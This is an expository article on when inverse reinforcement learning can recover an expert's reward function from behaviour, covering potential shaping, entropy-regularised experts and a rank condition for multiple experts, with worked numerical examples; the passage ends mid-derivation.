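# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning from multiple experts

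## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function represents what the agent is pursuing by assigning a number to every action in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem arises wherever people have a record of decisions but no written account of their purpose. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher studying physicians' treatment decisions and an engineer watching expert drivers in traffic.

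Many different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so observing behaviour may not be enough to determine a single reward. Reward identifiability is the study of when it is enough. Without further assumptions about the reward, observing one agent in one setting is never enough, but observing several agents can be. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer who watches agents pursue one reward under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different laws of motion, can recover that reward up to an added constant. A condition on the rank of a matrix determines whether the laws of motion differ enough.

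### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a car owner decides at the start of each month between two actions, driving on and visiting the garage. The car is in one of three states: sound, worn or broken down. A sound car driven for another month might stay sound with probability 0.9 and become worn with probability 0.1, while a garage visit makes any car sound again. These transition probabilities are written T(s'|s,a), the chance of state s' next month given state s and action a now. For each action, they form a matrix T_a with one row per current state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier months don't affect these probabilities. The reward r(s,a) is the month's convenience minus its expense, and the owner's reward function consists of six numbers, one for each pair of state and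 action. An MDP with a finite list of states and actions, like this one, is called tabular.

The owner cares about later months too, though less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the reward of each successive month once more: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten months away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward today. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value v(s) is the discounted total that the owner can expect when starting from s and following the policy:

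v(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s ]

A demonstration is a record of the states the owner met and the actions the owner took, month by month. It contains no rewards.

The environment consists of the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The discount factor is included because the observer has to know both beforehand, even though patience is a trait of the owner and not of the car. Abbring and Daljord (2020) describe it as well known that choices alone do not identify the discount factor, and note that empirical researchers usually fix its value for that reason.

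In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions, the environment and the policy of one or more experts, but not the reward. An expert is an agent whose behaviour the observer assumes serves that reward.

### Identification, estimation and transfer

Whether an observer can learn the owner's reward is really three questions, and discussions of IRL often run them together.

Identification concerns whether an observer with perfect knowledge of the policies could determine the reward. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) call two candidate explanations observationally equivalent if they imply the same choice probabilities in every state, and they call a model identified if no two different explanations are observationally equivalent. Identification does not depend on the amount of data. If two reward functions imply the same probability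 of a garage visit in each of the three states, even a century of monthly records will not show which one is correct.

An observer with a finite record has to estimate the expert's policy. Cao and colleagues treat this estimation separately from the inverse problem. In the car example, their estimate of the probability that the owner takes a worn car to the garage is the fraction of worn-car months in which the owner did so. As the record grows indefinitely, this fraction converges to the true probability, provided the car is worn infinitely often. A similar count gives the transition probabilities if every action keeps recurring in every state. Both conditions hold when the expert takes every action with positive probability and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. Identification theorems do not establish how fast the counts converge or how errors in them affect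 the inferred reward.

Transfer means using a reward recovered in one environment to predict behaviour in another. Suppose the owner moves to the coast, where salt makes cars rust sooner, and we want to predict how often the owner will now visit the garage. A copied policy is a poor guide because it repeats the inland habits, and this is the main reason for wanting a reward at all. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that an econometric model consists of people's optimal decision rules, which vary with the conditions people face, so a change in government policy alters the model that was supposed to forecast its effects. On their reading, finding some reward that fits past behaviour is not enough, because a valid prediction about a changed environment may need the specific reward that the agents face.

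Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe another case involving cars. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rates have varied so little that past records barely show how buyers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then computed how consumers with those preferences would behave under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel leaves most citizens better off, raises more total revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. A policy that only copied buyers' behaviour under the high tax could not have produced this forecast. But the forecast depends on the estimated preferences, and if a second set of preferences had fitted the Danish records equally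 well, it might have led to a different forecast.

Answering one of these questions does not guarantee an answer to another. An observer who cannot identify the reward may still be able to transfer it if all the remaining candidates predict the same behaviour in the new environment.

### The entropy-regularised expert

How much an observer can infer from a policy depends on how the expert chooses. An expert who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. Cao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. They instead study an expert who chooses actions with some randomness.

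This entropy-regularised expert maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. In each period the bonus is λH, where H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the Shannon entropy of the choice: zero when the choice is certain, largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ > 0 is the temperature. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')

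In state s the expert picks the probabilities m(a) that maximise Σ_a m(a)Q(s,a) + λH(m). Setting the derivative for each m(a) to zero, with a multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, makes λ log m(a) equal to Q(s,a) minus some number that is the same for all actions. Call that number v(s). Since the probabilities sum to one, it has to be

v(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

and the policy is

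π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ).

Substituting this policy into the expression the expert maximises gives v(s), so v(s) is the value of the state, including the entropy bonus.

The equation for v is the soft Bellman equation. An exactly optimal agent obeys the ordinary Bellman equation, which uses the maximum of Q(s,a) over the actions. The soft equation replaces this maximum with the logarithm of the sum, a smooth approximation that exceeds it by at most λ log k when there are k actions. Kang proves, for λ = 1, that one round of substitution multiplies the distance between any two guesses at the Q values by at most γ. The equation therefore has a single solution, and repeated substitution finds it.

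Some numbers help. Suppose that for a worn car a garage visit has a Q value one unit above that of driving on. At λ = 1 the owner visits the garage with probability 0.73, and at λ = 4 with probability 0.56. At λ = 0.1 the owner drives on about once in 22,000 such months. Because no probability is ever zero, an observer who knows the policy and the temperature can compute the gap:

λ log( π(a|s) / π(a'|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a')

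The formula holds at every positive temperature, so λ = 0.1 is no worse than λ = 1 for identification. Estimation is impractical at λ = 0.1, however, because an observer of one permanently worn car would wait about 1,800 years, on average, for the first month in which the owner kept driving.

The formula does not determine how a difference in Q divides between immediate reward and future value. An owner who takes a worn car to the garage may dislike driving a worn car, or may not mind it but fear the breakdown that could come next, and the policy is the same in both cases.

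The soft Bellman equation also makes Lucas's point precise. Suppose an observer proposes the reward λ log π(a|s), which depends only on the expert's policy. Because the action probabilities sum to one, the equation's solution is v = 0 in every state, and the predicted policy is the expert's own. Rawat and Rust use this candidate, with the temperature at 1, to warn that a reward can fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. The solution also remains v = 0 for any transition probabilities and discount factor, so this reward, like a copied policy, predicts that the owner will behave on the salty coast just as before.

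### Why an added constant never shows

Adding the same number c to the reward for every action in every state does not change the expert's policy. The expert collects an extra c in each period, which is worth c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) in total. Every Q(s,a) and every v(s) rises by that amount, so the difference between them, and therefore the policy, stays the same.

This argument holds for any transition probabilities and any discount factor below 1, so no collection of experts, however varied, can give the observer evidence about c. This is why theorems in the field guarantee recovery only "up to a constant". The limitation is mild, since c has no effect on behaviour in a new environment either.

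The constant has to be added to every reward. Adding a unit of reward only in months when the car is sound expresses a different preference and will usually change what the owner does. Doubling every reward at a fixed temperature λ has the same effect on the policy as halving λ, so an observer who knows λ can detect the doubling.

### Control theory, machine learning and economics

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem for control engineering, which is to find all performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. The analysis covered linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. Stuart Russell took up the question for machine learning in 1998 and, as Cao and colleagues report, observed that it is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse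 reinforcement learning*, then characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called this ambiguity degeneracy, and proposed choosing a reward from the set that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. This is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the expert's.

Economists had meanwhile reached the same policy through dynamic discrete choice models, which John Rust developed in the 1980s. Rust applied them to replacing bus engines, which is the car owner's problem for a fleet. In these models, each action's reward is r(s,a) plus a private shock that the agent sees and the economist does not. The agent always takes the action with the highest sum of Q(s,a) and shock, so its choice looks random only to the economist. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with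 scale λ, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. The agent then chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s,a)/λ) divided by the sum of that expression over all actions, which is the entropy-regularised expert's policy.

Kang proves the equivalence for shocks with mean zero and unit scale, which correspond to a temperature of 1. Under both accounts, the same reward and discount factor give the same Q values, policy and distribution over records of states and actions, so we cannot tell from such records which account is right. Rawat and Rust find it unclear, from an economist's standpoint, why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. Anyone who shares this doubt can interpret λ as the spread of influences that the observer does not see, without changing the mathematics.

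The negative results also carry over. Rust showed in 1994 that these models are in general not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out how much more must be fixed to identify them. In their two-period model, once the observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference action, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the choice probabilities. If the observer fixes those quantities differently, another set fits equally well. They connect this to Charles Manski's 1993 result that every dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one, in which the discount factor is zero. The reward λ log π gives a static model of this kind.

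The two literatures reach the same result when the discount factor and the shock distribution are given, and Kang states it as one theorem: in a fixed environment, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Potential shaping adds some function of the current state to the reward and subtracts that function's discounted expected value in the next state.

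## What the behaviour of one expert determines

The policy of one entropy-regularised expert, acting in one known environment, determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove this, and their proof shows that the missing information is the expert's value function. An observer who knew the policy and the value of every state could calculate the reward exactly. But every value function is compatible with every policy, so the policy alone does not constrain the values.

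Their theorem needs one piece of notation. The operator D turns a function v of the state into a function of state and action:

(Dv)(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')

Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward leads an entropy-regularised expert to follow π and gives the states the values v:

r = λ log π + Dv

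At most one reward r gives an expert both the policy π and the value v. Such an expert satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s'), so r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s').

It remains to show that this reward works however arbitrarily we chose v. Let V be the value function that an expert with this reward really has, and write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Putting the reward into the soft Bellman equation and cancelling terms gives

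exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) g(s') ).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of exponentials whose exponents all lie between γ min g and γ max g, so g(s) lies between them too. In the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive, and by the same reasoning min g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the expert's policy is π. This argument follows Cao and colleagues, except that they obtain the two bounds from Jensen's inequality.

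The theorem holds for any policy whose probabilities are all positive, and for every temperature, discount factor and set of transition probabilities. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will therefore still find rewards that fit a single expert perfectly, and will be unable to detect the mistake from the fit.

### The shaping subspace

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy gives |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. That leaves |S| numbers free, which Cao and colleagues identify with the values v(s). In the car example, the observer is trying to recover six numbers from three.

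The shaping subspace U is the set of all functions Dv. Its dimension is |S|, because D never maps two different functions to the same function. If it did, their difference w would satisfy w(s) = γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') for every state and action. The largest absolute value of w would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if w is zero.

Any two rewards that fit the policy share the term λ log π, so they differ by an element of U. Conversely, adding Dw to a reward that fits gives another that fits, with values v + w. The feasible reward set is therefore r + U, the true reward plus the whole shaping subspace. U always contains the constant rewards, since D maps the constant c to (1 − γ)c. Constant shifts are harmless, so the ambiguity that matters has |S| − 1 dimensions. It vanishes when there is only one state, since the expert's actions then cannot affect later states.

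The policy does determine the difference in expected discounted total reward between any two plans that start in the same state. Adding Dw to the reward changes the total of every plan starting in state s by w(s), because the γw(s') subtracted in each period cancels the discounted w(s') added in the next. The difference is therefore the same under every reward in r + U.

Conversely, if two rewards agree on all these comparisons, then their difference d has the same total w(s) from state s under every plan. Taking action a first and then continuing gives w(s) = d(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s'), so d = Dw. One expert's policy therefore determines how plans with a common starting state compare in the expert's own environment, and nothing else about the reward.

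### Where the name comes from

Potential shaping began as a tool for designing rewards. A learning agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may take very long to find it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, but these can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

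*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to avoid such failures. The designer attaches a potential Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. An agent that circles back then loses the extra reward it gained by moving towards the goal. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation shows that the optimal policies stay the same, because every action in state s loses the same amount. Averaged over the next state, the added reward is −DΦ, which is an element of U.

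*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to entropy-regularised agents, whose values also fall by Φ(s). Adding a potential therefore leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so a designer can add one safely and an observer cannot detect it.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. If the designer does not know the transition probabilities and assumes nothing more about the MDP, any change other than shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number may lead to suboptimal policies. An observer in the inverse problem does know the transition probabilities, and Cao and colleagues point out that many rewards besides the shaped ones can then make a given policy exactly optimal. For an entropy-regularised expert, only the shaped rewards are consistent with the policy,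 because the choice probabilities also show how much better one action is than another.

Klassen remarks that setting Φ to the optimal value function would reduce all values to zero and make learning easy, because the agent would no longer have to look ahead. For the entropy-regularised expert, this choice turns the true reward r into r − Dv, which equals λ log π. The log-policy reward from the previous section is therefore the true reward shaped by the expert's value function, so each immediate reward already includes the future value the expert expects.

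### A two-state example

An example with exact numbers shows what this does to a forecast. There are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "go". The discount factor is 1/2 and the temperature is 1. The true reward is

r(1,stay) = ln 6, r(1,go) = ln 5, r(2,stay) = ln 36, r(2,go) = ln 56.

Staying always leaves the state unchanged. Going always switches to the other state in environment 1, but only half the time in environment 2. An expert with this reward behaves as follows.

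| | stay in 1 | go in 1 | stay in 2 | go in 2 | v(1) | v(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 3/10 | 7/10 | 9/14 | 5/14 | 2 ln 20 | 2 ln 56 |
| Environment 2 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 9/16 | 7/16 | 2 ln 16 | 2 ln 64 |

We can check state 1 in environment 1 by adding half the next state's value to each reward, which gives Q(1,stay) = ln 6 + ln 20 = ln 120 and Q(1,go) = ln 5 + ln 56 = ln 280. The soft Bellman equation requires v(1) = ln(120 + 280) = ln 400, which is 2 ln 20, and the probabilities of stay and go are 120/400 and 280/400.

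In environment 2, the action "go" in state 1 leads to either state with equal probability, so the expected next value is ln 16 + ln 64 = 2 ln 32. Then Q(1,go) = ln 5 + ln 32 = ln 160 and Q(1,stay) = ln 6 + ln 16 = ln 96. Since 160 + 96 = 256, the value of state 1 is ln 256 = 2 ln 16, and the expert chooses "go" with probability 5/8 and "stay" with probability 3/8.

Suppose an observer sees only environment 1 and proposes the reward log π, whose entries are ln(3/10), ln(7/10), ln(9/14) and ln(5/14). As the previous section showed, such a reward fits perfectly with v = 0 and predicts the same policy under any dynamics. The observer therefore predicts that the expert in environment 2 will stay in state 1 with probability 3/10 and go with probability 7/10, but the actual probabilities are 3/8 and 5/8.

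In state 1, the immediate reward for staying (ln 6) is slightly higher than for going (ln 5). The expert still usually goes because state 2 has a higher value, and goes less often in environment 2 because going often fails there. The log-policy reward leads to the error because it encodes the 7-to-3 preference for going as a higher immediate reward for that action, which an unreliable transition would not reduce.

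Cao and colleagues find the same assumption in a family of maximum-entropy IRL methods. These methods assume that, apart from the transition probabilities, a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. This amounts to making π(a|s) proportional to exp(r(s,a)), as if the value function were constant. They conclude that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

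The ambiguity is larger if the reward may depend on the next state s'. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an entropy-regularised policy determines a reward r(s,a,s') up to potential shaping and what they call S'-redistribution. An S'-redistribution is any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state, such as raising the reward for one next state and lowering it for another to compensate. Rewards of the form r(s,a) don't depend on the next state, so S'-redistribution cannot change them and the theorem reduces to r + U.

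Adamczyk and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state but claim that every reward change that preserves the policy comes from a potential. This is true only after averaging over next states. In environment 2, adding one unit to the reward when going from state 1 succeeds and subtracting one when it fails does not change the policy, but no potential produces this change in reward.

Skalse and colleagues also trace the shaping ambiguity to the unknown level of the soft Q values in each state. The policy determines only the differences between Q values in the same state. An observer who knew the Q values themselves would face only the redistribution ambiguity.

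Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. Any reward that fits the expert is enough to compute an optimal policy for environment 1 itself, but it may fail when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, redistribution in the old one can give that action any expected reward in the new one.

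In the example, going from state 1 never ends in state 1 in environment 1, so the expert's behaviour in that environment carries no information about the reward for that outcome. In environment 2, that outcome occurs half the time.

Writing the reward as r(s,a) rules this out by assumption. It implies that going from state 1 gives an immediate reward of ln 5 whether or not the move succeeds, which would be false for an expert who is rewarded only on arrival. Even when the assumption is true, the ambiguity from shaping remains, and the log-policy reward shows that shaping alone can make a forecast wrong.

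### What more data adds

More demonstrations from the same expert improve only the estimate of the policy. The observed frequency of staying in state 1 of environment 1 will typically be within 0.5 percentage points of 3/10 after 10,000 visits, and within 0.05 percentage points after a million. Every reward in r + U remains feasible in both cases.

Some inverse methods only imitate the expert's policy. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a common formulation of IRL for problems with a fixed number of periods. They prove that searching among rewards of the form λ log π is equivalent, even on finite data, to fitting the policy by maximum likelihood.

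Other methods use a rule to pick one compatible reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. They prove that an estimate from N observations approaches this reward, with a squared error that falls roughly as 1/N when the expert's policy belongs to a suitable class of limited complexity. They state that the rule selects one compatible reward without removing the ambiguity.

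Economists often fix the reward of one action, the anchor action, in every state instead. Kang calls this a normalisation, because for any policy there is a reward that fits it and gives the anchor action zero. This is right for behaviour in one environment, but in a forecast for another environment, the zero is an assumption about the expert's reward and can be false. The table compares four rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour in environment 1 exactly. Its last two columns give the probabilities of staying that each reward implies in environment 2.

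| Reward | r(1,stay) | r(1,go) | r(2,stay) | r(2,go) | stay in 1 | stay in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.79 | 1.61 | 3.58 | 4.03 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| Log-policy | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −1.03 | 0.300 | 0.643 |
| Smallest weighted square | −0.66 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.310 | 0.632 |
| Staying fixed at zero | 0 | 1.61 | 0 | −1.35 | 0.250 | 0.698 |

Under the true reward, staying has a higher immediate reward than going in state 1 and a lower one in state 2. The other three rewards reverse both orderings. Fixing the reward for staying at zero gives the worst forecast, because the true reward for staying differs greatly between the two states.

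All four rewards give the same comparisons between plans in environment 1. From state 1, going once and then staying for ever earns r(1,go) + r(2,stay), while staying from the start earns 2r(1,stay). The difference is ln 5, or 1.61, in every row. The forecasts differ because going once no longer guarantees arrival in state 2.

An anchor works if the observer knows its reward from some other source. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost the model takes as given. An observer who knew that the rewards for staying are ln 6 in state 1 and ln 36 in state 2 could compute v(1)/2 = ln 6 − ln(3/10) = ln 20, then v(2)/2 = ln 56 in the same way, and from these the two rewards for going. The observer could instead use the behaviour of a second expert in environment 2, which is enough to recover this reward up to a constant.

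### States the expert never visits

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the policy in every state. If the observer instead sees only recorded paths, a large enough collection covers every state that some sequence of actions can reach from the starting point, but no others. Skalse and colleagues show that observing paths instead of the full policy lets the rewards of unreachable transitions take any values but adds no other ambiguity.

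An unreachable state leaves more reward parameters free than a reachable one. Suppose the example had a third state, from which the agent could move to state 1 or 2 but which it could not reach from either. An expert who starts in state 1 never acts in the third state, so both of that state's rewards are free, and the number of free parameters rises from two to four. If the expert had visited the third state, the policy there would have given one constraint on its two rewards, leaving one free parameter.

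These rewards do not affect behaviour in the original environment, but they do once new dynamics lead into the third state. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some rewards over others. Longer records from the same starting point cannot help determine the missing rewards, but a record that begins in the third state can, though only up to shaping.

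States that the expert can reach but rarely does pose an estimation problem, which more data can solve. A single long record may not be enough, because the expert may pass through a state once and never return, in which case the observer needs many records that each start afresh. A small average error also does not guarantee accuracy in rarely visited states. Belomestny and colleagues weight errors by how often the expert visits each state in the long run, so their bound allows large errors in these states.

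## Two or more experts and the rank condition

One expert's policy narrows the reward to the set r + U₁, where r is the true reward and U₁ is the shaping subspace of that expert's environment. A second expert who pursues the same reward in another environment narrows it to r + U₂. Together, the two policies narrow the reward to the overlap of these sets, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as r + (U₁ ∩ U₂). The intersection U₁ ∩ U₂ consists of the reward changes that count as potential shaping in both environments. It always includes constant changes, and if it includes nothing else, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

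The car example shows why we can reasonably hope that two experts identify the reward up to a constant. The reward has six entries, so the candidates form a five-dimensional space if we ignore the constant. Each expert narrows the candidates to a two-dimensional plane in that space. Both planes contain the true reward, and in five dimensions, two planes that share a point usually share no others.

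Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one expert who adapts to a changing environment provides the same information as two experts, as long as the reward stays fixed. For example, a car owner who moves from an inland town to the salty coast counts as two experts.

### Equating the two expressions for the reward

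Write π₁, v₁ and D₁ for the first expert's policy, value function and operator, and π₂, v₂ and D₂ for the second's. Each expert's policy and values together give the reward, and both must give the same one:

r = λ log π₁ + D₁v₁ = λ log π₂ + D₂v₂

Moving the unknown values to the left and the known policies to the right gives

D₁v₁ − D₂v₂ = λ log π₂ − λ log π₁

This is a system of |S||A| linear equations, one for each state-action pair, in 2|S| unknowns, which are the two experts' values in each state. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. both start from this system. The coefficients on the left-hand side come from the transition probabilities and the discount factors, and the policies appear only on the right-hand side.

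For every solution (v₁, v₂), the reward λ log π₁ + D₁v₁ fits both experts. Two solutions differ by some pair (w₁, w₂) with D₁w₁ = D₂w₂, so their rewards differ by D₁w₁, which lies in both U₁ and U₂. Conversely, any x in both subspaces equals D₁w₁ = D₂w₂ for some w₁ and w₂, and adding (w₁, w₂) to a solution gives another solution and adds x to the reward. The system therefore determines the reward exactly up to an element of U₁ ∩ U₂.

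It can also have no solution if the experts do not share a reward, so comparing two policies can reveal a false assumption that examining one policy cannot.

### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if D₁w₁ = D₂w₂ holds only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. They prove that two experts in value-distinguishing environments determine the reward up to a constant, provided a common reward exists.

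As stated, the definition is about all possible pairs of functions, and Rolland and colleagues object that this makes it hard to check. They replace it with a calculation. Write D₁ as a matrix by stacking the blocks I − γ₁T_a, one for each action, where I is the identity matrix and T_a contains the first environment's transition probabilities. Do the same for D₂ and place the two side by side. The resulting matrix [D₁ D₂] has |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

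rank [D₁ D₂] = 2|S| − 1

The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are linearly independent. Subtracting it from the total number of columns gives the dimension of the kernel, the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Here those vectors are pairs of functions with D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ = 0, and changing the sign of w₂ turns them into the solutions of D₁w₁ = D₂w₂. Each solution gives one element of U₁ ∩ U₂. Each element comes from only one solution, because neither D₁ nor D₂ maps two different functions to the same function. Hence

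dim(U₁ ∩ U₂) = 2|S| − rank [D₁ D₂]

The intersection contains the constants, so its dimension is at least one and the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. The rank reaches this maximum exactly when the intersection contains only the constants.

The two conditions are equivalent. Suppose D₁w₁ = D₂w₂ and w₁ is a constant c. Then D₁w₁ is the constant (1 − γ₁)c. The only function that D₂ maps to (1 − γ₁)c is the constant (1 − γ₁)c/(1 − γ₂), so w₂ must be that constant. Thus if either w₁ or w₂ is constant, the other is too, and so is the change in the reward. Conversely, if the change in the reward is constant, w₁ and w₂ must both be constant. Environments are therefore value-distinguishing exactly when U₁ and U₂ share only constants, which is the rank condition.

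The condition is sufficient because the feasible reward set is r + (U₁ ∩ U₂), which contains only constant shifts of r when the condition holds. It is necessary because, when it fails, some non-constant x is potential shaping in both environments. Experts with rewards r and r + x then behave identically in each environment, so no inference method can distinguish the two rewards.

The matrix does not depend on the policies, the reward or the temperature. An observer who knows the transition probabilities and discount factors can therefore test a pair of environments before collecting any demonstrations, and look for another pair if the test fails. For the same reason, a pair of environments allows recovery of either every reward or none. However, the test gives only a yes or no, and an observer with finite data can still infer the wrong reward from environments that barely pass.

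If both experts act in the same environment, then D₁ = D₂ and the rank is only |S|. The intersection is all of U₁, so the second expert doesn't narrow down the reward any further, even if its temperature is different and known.

The test also fails when there is only one action and more than one state, since the matrix then has only |S| rows. With at least two actions, the required rank is possible.

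### Recovering the two-state reward

The two-state example from the previous section passes the test. Staying has the same effect in both environments, so the equations D₁w₁ = D₂w₂ for staying reduce to w₁ = w₂ in each state. Call the common function w. The equation for going from state 1 is then

w(1) − w(2)/2 = 3w(1)/4 − w(2)/4

which holds only if w(1) = w(2). The shared functions are the constants, and the rank is 3, as required for two states.

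To find the reward, we put in the policies. In environment 1 the expert stays in state 1 with probability 3/10, and in environment 2 with probability 3/8. With a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 1/2, the two expressions for r(1,stay) are

ln(3/10) + v₁(1)/2 = ln(3/8) + v₂(1)/2

so v₁(1) − v₂(1) = 2 ln(5/4). In state 2 the probabilities of staying are 9/14 and 9/16, and the same step gives v₁(2) − v₂(2) = 2 ln(7/8).

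These two results compare the experts with each other, but the observer needs to compare the states. The equation for going from state 1 does this, because going leads to state 2 for certain in environment 1 and only half the time in environment 2:

ln(7/10) + v₁(1) − v₁(2)/2 = ln(5/8) + 3v₂(1)/4 − v₂(2)/4

Replacing v₂(1) with v₁(1) − 2 ln(5/4) and v₂(2) with v₁(2) − 2 ln(7/8), and collecting terms, leaves

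v₁(2) − v₁(1) = 2 ln(14/5)

All the reward differences follow. Between the two states,

r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) = ln(9/14) − ln(3/10) + (v₁(2) − v₁(1))/2 = ln(15/7) + ln(14/5) = ln 6

In state 1, the reward for going minus the reward for staying is ln(7/3) − ln(14/5) = ln(5/6), which is negative. In state 2, the same difference is ln(5/9) + ln(14/5) = ln(14/9). If the observer sets r(1,stay) to zero, the four rewards are 0, ln(5/6), ln 6 and ln(28/3). Adding ln 6 to each gives the true reward.

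We have not yet used the equation for going from state 2. Since the matrix has four rows and rank 3, this equation adds no information about the values, but we can use it to test whether the experts share a reward. Adding the two equations for going and subtracting the two for staying cancels all the values. The resulting condition on the policies is that the odds of going rather than staying, multiplied across the two states, must be the same in both environments. The product is 7/3 × 5/9 = 35/27 in environment 1 and 5/3 × 7/9 = 35/27 in environment 2, so the condition holds. Experts with different rewards would usually fail this test, although some would pass by coincidence. In general, two experts in environments that satisfy the rank condition provide |S||A| − 2|S| + 1 such tests.

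For larger problems, a computer can solve the system by least squares. Rolland and colleagues give an algorithm for this, but it needs two corrections. First, it inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the reward is identifiable only up to a constant, because the constant always leaves one direction undetermined. Setting one value to zero or using a pseudoinverse avoids this. Second, the algorithm's last line gives the value terms the wrong sign. The correct formula, used above, is r = λ log π₁ + D₁v₁.

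### Experts who differ only in patience

Two experts may face the same transition probabilities but have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues find that any two different discount factors are enough to identify the reward in a one-dimensional model with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. In a tabular MDP, whether two discount factors are enough depends on the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition.

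To derive it, write out D₁w₁ = D₂w₂ for one action a:

w₁ − γ₁T_a w₁ = w₂ − γ₂T_a w₂

Both sides now contain the same matrix T_a, so we can collect its terms:

w₁ − w₂ = T_a u, where u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂

The left side does not depend on the action, so T_a u must be the same for every action, which means (T_a − T_a')u = 0 for every pair of actions a and a'. For a fixed action a, stacking the matrices T_a − T_a' for all other actions a' gives a matrix that maps constant functions to zero, because the rows of every transition matrix sum to one. Its rank is therefore at most |S| − 1, and the rank condition requires equality.

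If it does, u is a constant c. Then w₁ − w₂ = c and γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ = c. Subtracting γ₂ times the first equation from the second gives (γ₁ − γ₂)w₁ = (1 − γ₂)c. Since the discount factors differ, w₁ is constant, and the environments are value-distinguishing.

If the rank is lower, there is a non-constant u for which T_a u is the same function z under every action. The functions

w₁ = (u − γ₂z)/(γ₁ − γ₂) and w₂ = (u − γ₁z)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

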